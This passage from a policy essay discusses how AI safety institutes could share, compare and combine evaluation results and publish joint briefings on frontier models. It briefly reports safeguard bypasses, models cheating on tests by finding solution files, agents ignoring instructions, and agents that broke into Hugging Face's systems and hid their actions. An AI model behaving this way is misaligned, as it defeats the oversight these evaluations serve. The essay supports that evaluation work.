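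The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sorts information by audience instead, which helps with the middle tier. If an institute finds a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, the public could learn that the safeguards failed and how often. Trusted bodies, which the Canadian institute says include the members of the Network, could receive the method through a secure channel. The developer would get everything it needs to fix the fault. If the test questions themselves are dangerous, an institute could tell outsiders how it wrote and checked them, and perhaps share a few harmless imitations.

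Institutes have their own secrets to protect as well as developers' secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing protect evaluators' information particularly poorly.

A German institute that tests a model against a copy of the power grid may be unable to show the test to its partners. It could still share the result, such as "the model reached the control system in 4 of 20 attempts", and name an official who can vouch for it.

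A combined account therefore needs two versions. The public one would give findings without methods, and the restricted one would go to governments that the contributing institutes trust.

### Making results comparable

In February 2026 the Network published the practices its members had agreed on, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Evaluators should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. They should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. Tests should take account of different languages and cultures. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and explain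 the main findings in words non-specialists can follow.

Few scientists would object to any of this. The questions the members left open are harder, and several of them bear directly on a joint account:

- Should every test rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators with little time or money measure first?
- Which details should they share?
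- How much freedom should a standard report template allow?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and not only the model inside it?

The template matters because an editor cannot tell whether two institutes' scores conflict if only one reports how many attempts it allowed. A short list of compulsory fields, with free text for everything else, would probably be enough.

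In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It explains how to run an existing test from start to finish, and covers tests that software or an AI model can grade.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help someone with little training do advanced chemistry. It writes down that purpose, then defines what it will measure, perhaps the ability to answer graduate-level chemistry questions. A model could answer the questions correctly and still be a poor guide in a laboratory, so the institute has to explain why they are a reasonable stand-in. It also checks whether the best models already get nearly everything right, which would make the test useless for comparing them. Finally, it checks whether the questions may have been in the models'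 training data.

The next step is elicitation, in which the institute tries different prompts and settings to get the model's best performance. It must not tune them on the questions it will use for the final score. As a starting point, the document suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. With 200 questions, the institute might explore with 4, tune on 146 and report results on the remaining 50. If it tuned on all 200, its prompts could fit the quirks of those questions and inflate the score.

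Grading must follow the same criteria for every model, but prompts can differ because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance. If an AI model does the grading, people must check a representative sample of its decisions. The institute keeps full logs and records the exact version of the model, the settings, the state of the safeguards and the company that hosted the model. The host matters because two companies can run the same model in ways that give it materially different abilities.

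Under these rules, the three institutes in the Network's 2024 pilot might still have got different scores on the reading test, but it would have been obvious that the American team had worked harder on its prompts. That is more useful for a combined account than identical scores, because an editor can work with different scores if the reasons for them are on record.

The document leaves out much of the evidence that governments have needed most this year. It does not cover safeguard tests, such as the one in which a custom algorithm got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. It also does not cover studies of how a model tends to behave or trials of how much a model helps human volunteers. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents, such as the one that produced AISI's Zero Energy results, to other guides, though many of its practices also apply to agent tests. UK AISI reports that members will next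 work on further practices, with particular attention to agents.

Interpretation is also outside the document's scope. The document was not meant to settle how much risk is tolerable, but an account for ministers has to address that question.

Shared software helps with part of the problem. Inspect, AISI's free package, sends test questions to a model, handles errors and records what happens. It comes with many public benchmarks, as does Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore. An institute that uses either package writes less of its own code, so it has fewer chances to make mistakes, and a partner can rerun its test more easily.

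Institutes that use Inspect still have to choose which question to ask and write careful prompts. Inspect also doesn't correct a lenient AI grader or a faulty puzzle, so a fault that institutes share could still look like international agreement.

Institutes also need to report uncertainty in the same way. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 might be no better. Without the intervals, a newspaper or a minister could easily read the two scores as a ranking.

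### Choosing a rule for combining results

Even when results from several institutes are comparable, averaging them is often wrong. The Network's July document recommends average scores for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

In a hypothetical example, three institutes give the same model the same 100 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into simulated computers. The model completes 30 tasks for one institute, 34 for another and 55 for the third, an average of just under 40. Chance could explain the difference between 30 and 34, because their confidence intervals overlap (about 22% to 40% and about 25% to 44%). Chance is unlikely to explain the 55, because its interval starts at about 45%, above the other two.

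The logs then show that the third institute let the model run programs and retry after mistakes, while the others only let it type answers. The two low scores accurately measure what the model can do with poor tools. But a criminal can give it good tools, so a government planning its defences should use 55%. A figure of 40% would describe a situation that none of the institutes tested.

Always taking the highest score would cause a different error. If ten institutes each ran 100 such tasks on a model whose true success rate was 34%, the best of the ten scores would average about 41% through luck alone. A high score can also come from cheating, since models sometimes look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. The better rule is to take the highest score that a second institute confirms by reading the logs and repeating the set-up on new tasks.

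Sharing results task by task would show how many tasks the model solved at one institute or another, which can't be worked out from the totals. If the first two institutes between them got the model to solve eight tasks that the third did not, the model can do at least 63 of the 100. The institutes also have to agree on how many attempts at each task to count. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may lack some skill that the task needs, but an attacker who can easily retry will still do better than the single-attempt score.

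For safeguards, the lowest result usually matters most. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in one language, 97% in another and 80% in a third. The average is about 92%. If only 1% of users write in the third language and 9% in the second, the average weighted by users is 97.7%, and the weakness barely shows. Yet anyone with translation software can write in the third language, where one dangerous request in five succeeds. With 100 requests per language, the 95% confidence interval for the third result is about 71% to 87%, so the low score is unlikely to be due to chance.

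The institutes should still check whether the answers in the third language would be useful to an attacker. In the Network's agent exercise, a model seemed safer in Farsi partly because it was worse at carrying out instructions. A model can also refuse less often in a language but give useless help. Until somebody has checked, the headline should still include the 80% figure.

Institutes are more likely to detect rare behaviour if they combine their test runs. If an agent ignores its instructions in 1% of runs, an institute that does 100 independent runs has a 37% chance of missing the behaviour. Three institutes with 300 independent runs between them have only a 5% chance of missing it. This is one of the best arguments for a joint report, because each institute might otherwise report in good faith that it had found no problem. The runs can be combined only if the institutes tested the same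 version of the model in sufficiently similar conditions.

| Question | Invented results | Rule | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could a determined attacker do with the model? | 30%, 34%, 55% | highest result that survives a check | about 55% of tasks |
| Do the safeguards hold in every language? | 98%, 97%, 80% | lowest result | one request in five succeeds in the weakest language |
| How accurate is it for ordinary users? | 88%, 90%, 92% | average, if the tests are equally good | about 90% |
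| Does it ever ignore instructions? | 0, 0 and 1 cases in 100 runs each | add up the runs and describe the case | one case in 300 runs |

Institutes should choose the rule for combining their results before they see them. Otherwise, a ministry that wanted to promote a model could pick the average of 40%, and one that wanted to ban it could pick an unchecked result of 55%. The Network's document recommends that evaluators write down and approve their plans before testing, and the editors of a joint report could do the same with their rules.

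These rules can't combine findings on different subjects into one score. A nonprofit's finding that a model sometimes deceives its users doesn't cancel out a good result on biology. The account should keep the two findings separate, as the February consensus implies, and explain any way one makes the other worse.

### Three reports that governments already have

Policymakers already receive several broad accounts of AI risk. Three of them come close to what Irving described, but each lacks something important.

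| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Frontier AI Trends Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | more than 100 independent experts | 40 independent experts | Britain's AISI |
| Main evidence | existing research | existing research | AISI's own tests |
| Editions | second edition, February 2026 | preliminary report, July 2026; brief, September 2026 | first edition, December 2025 |
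| Speed | yearly, with two shorter updates in 2025 | yearly, with briefs in between | periodic; AISI reports on single models within days |
| Confidential results | no known access | no known access | AISI has its own |
| Known use by governments | background for India's AI summit; Australia's government published it | background for UN talks in Geneva | unconfirmed |

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. It came out on 3 February, in time to inform the summit in India that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It makes no specific policy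 recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*).

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who edit the International AI Safety Report, explained that a single yearly report could not keep up with the field. They therefore introduced shorter Key Updates, published on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The February 2026 edition predates Claude Mythos by two months, so a minister who relied on it today would miss most of the hacking results that have worried governments since.

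The UN panel has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and had confirmed its 40 members by February 2026. That month, AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compared the panel's intended role to that of the IPCC. The members include scientists from China, Russia and Iran as well as the United States and Britain. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so Chinese experts can contribute to a shared assessment even though China is outside the Network.

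The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the Geneva talks. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Those countries would gain most from a joint account of the evidence, and they would need it in plain language.

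The panel has since shown that it can work faster. On 21 September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". The panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It distinguished what the incident had demonstrated from what more capable agents might do later. The brief is a good model for a fast assessment, though it covered one public incident and the panel did not have to reconcile secret test results. The next full report is due in time for a second round of talks in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

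AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report has the opposite strengths. It can draw on AISI's own tests, which by CEPA's count cover more than 30 frontier models, many of which AISI saw before release. But the report is the work of one institute in one country, and AISI chooses what to publish. The clearest case of a government acting on AISI's evidence was the British letter to business leaders in April, which followed AISI's separate report on Mythos.

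The first two reports also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and both groups review much of the same research. A government that reads the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

### What a faster joint briefing would need

A joint briefing on one important model could fill the gap between these reports. It would be a few pages long and appear within about ten days of the model's release. AISI published its Mythos results in six days, so ten days is realistic for institutes that have tested a model before launch. Other institutes could add their results in a second version a few weeks later.

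The briefing would need a small permanent team with security clearances and some experience of running tests, perhaps four editors from different institutes and one from a nonprofit. Each contributor would fill in the same short form, giving the model version, number of attempts, tools, state of the safeguards and results. The Canadian institute points to a report template from the American centre that could be a starting point. The developer would get two days to correct factual errors and flag trade secrets, but no veto over the findings.

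For an imaginary model, the public version might contain a table like this:

| Question | Finding | Who tested | Disagreement or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it break into company networks? | yes, in about half the tasks | three institutes | two got about a third, with weaker tools |
| Do its safeguards hold? | well in two languages, poorly in a third | two institutes | nobody has tested Arabic |
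| Can it help make biological weapons? | more than the previous model | one institute | no second test; details restricted |
| Does it ignore instructions? | one case in 300 runs | two institutes and a nonprofit | the developer disputes the cause |
| Does it make users emotionally dependent? | unknown | nobody | no test planned |

The last column may be the most valuable, because it would show a minister that nobody has tested for emotional dependence. Each briefing should also have an expiry date, since a new version of the model can make it wrong.

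The hardest requirement would be getting developers to let institutes such as AISI share early results with named partners. The US government might also object, as it did in September. The Network could avoid this problem by starting with an open-weight model, which would let the editors test their form and rules. The UN panel could then use the public briefings as evidence and share them with countries that have no institute.

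### False consensus, political editing and delay

A joint account could make institutes seem to agree more than they do. In the hacking example, two of the three institutes found that the model succeeded about a third of the time, so an editor looking for a majority view would have chosen that number, which was wrong. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, said its members had been deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Requiring consensus protects the panel's credibility, but it can exclude an early warning from a single team.

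The panel also states in its disclaimer that members do not necessarily endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which members doubted which points. A joint briefing should name the institute that disagrees and briefly give its reason. Ministers may find this less convenient than a single answer, but they are used to conflicting advice and can use a recorded disagreement to see where another test would help.

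Political editing is harder to prevent, because institutes belong to governments. When the Network published its consensus in February, the American statement called it "preliminary" and said the centre's participation aimed to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). There is no sign that politics changed the technical list. But a government that attaches such aims to a list of good testing habits might also want a say over findings that make an American company look bad or a Chinese one look good.

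The best protection against government pressure is probably the International AI Safety Report's arrangement, in which governments nominate advisers but the experts decide what to write. The IPCC's procedure, in which governments approve the summary line by line, would be too slow and would give each government a chance to soften the text. However, editors from national institutes are public employees and cannot be as independent as university professors. They could publish their rules for combining results in advance and send every government the text at the same time. If a government withdrew its institute's results, the briefing could note the withdrawal without revealing the results.

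The objection most likely to defeat a joint report is that it would take too long. Each additional institute adds another set of logs to check and another ministry that wants to see the draft. Three institutes might finish in ten days, but ten could take two months, and by then the developer may have released a new version. The editors should therefore publish whatever they have on a fixed date and note which contributions are missing.

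Publishing quickly also has a drawback, because an unedited document will contain more mistakes. Even the Network's carefully prepared report on its agent exercise swapped the results of two models. Editors can correct a public briefing within hours if they number its versions. If an institute finds an immediate danger, it should warn the developer and the governments it trusts on the same day, and the editors can update the briefing afterwards.
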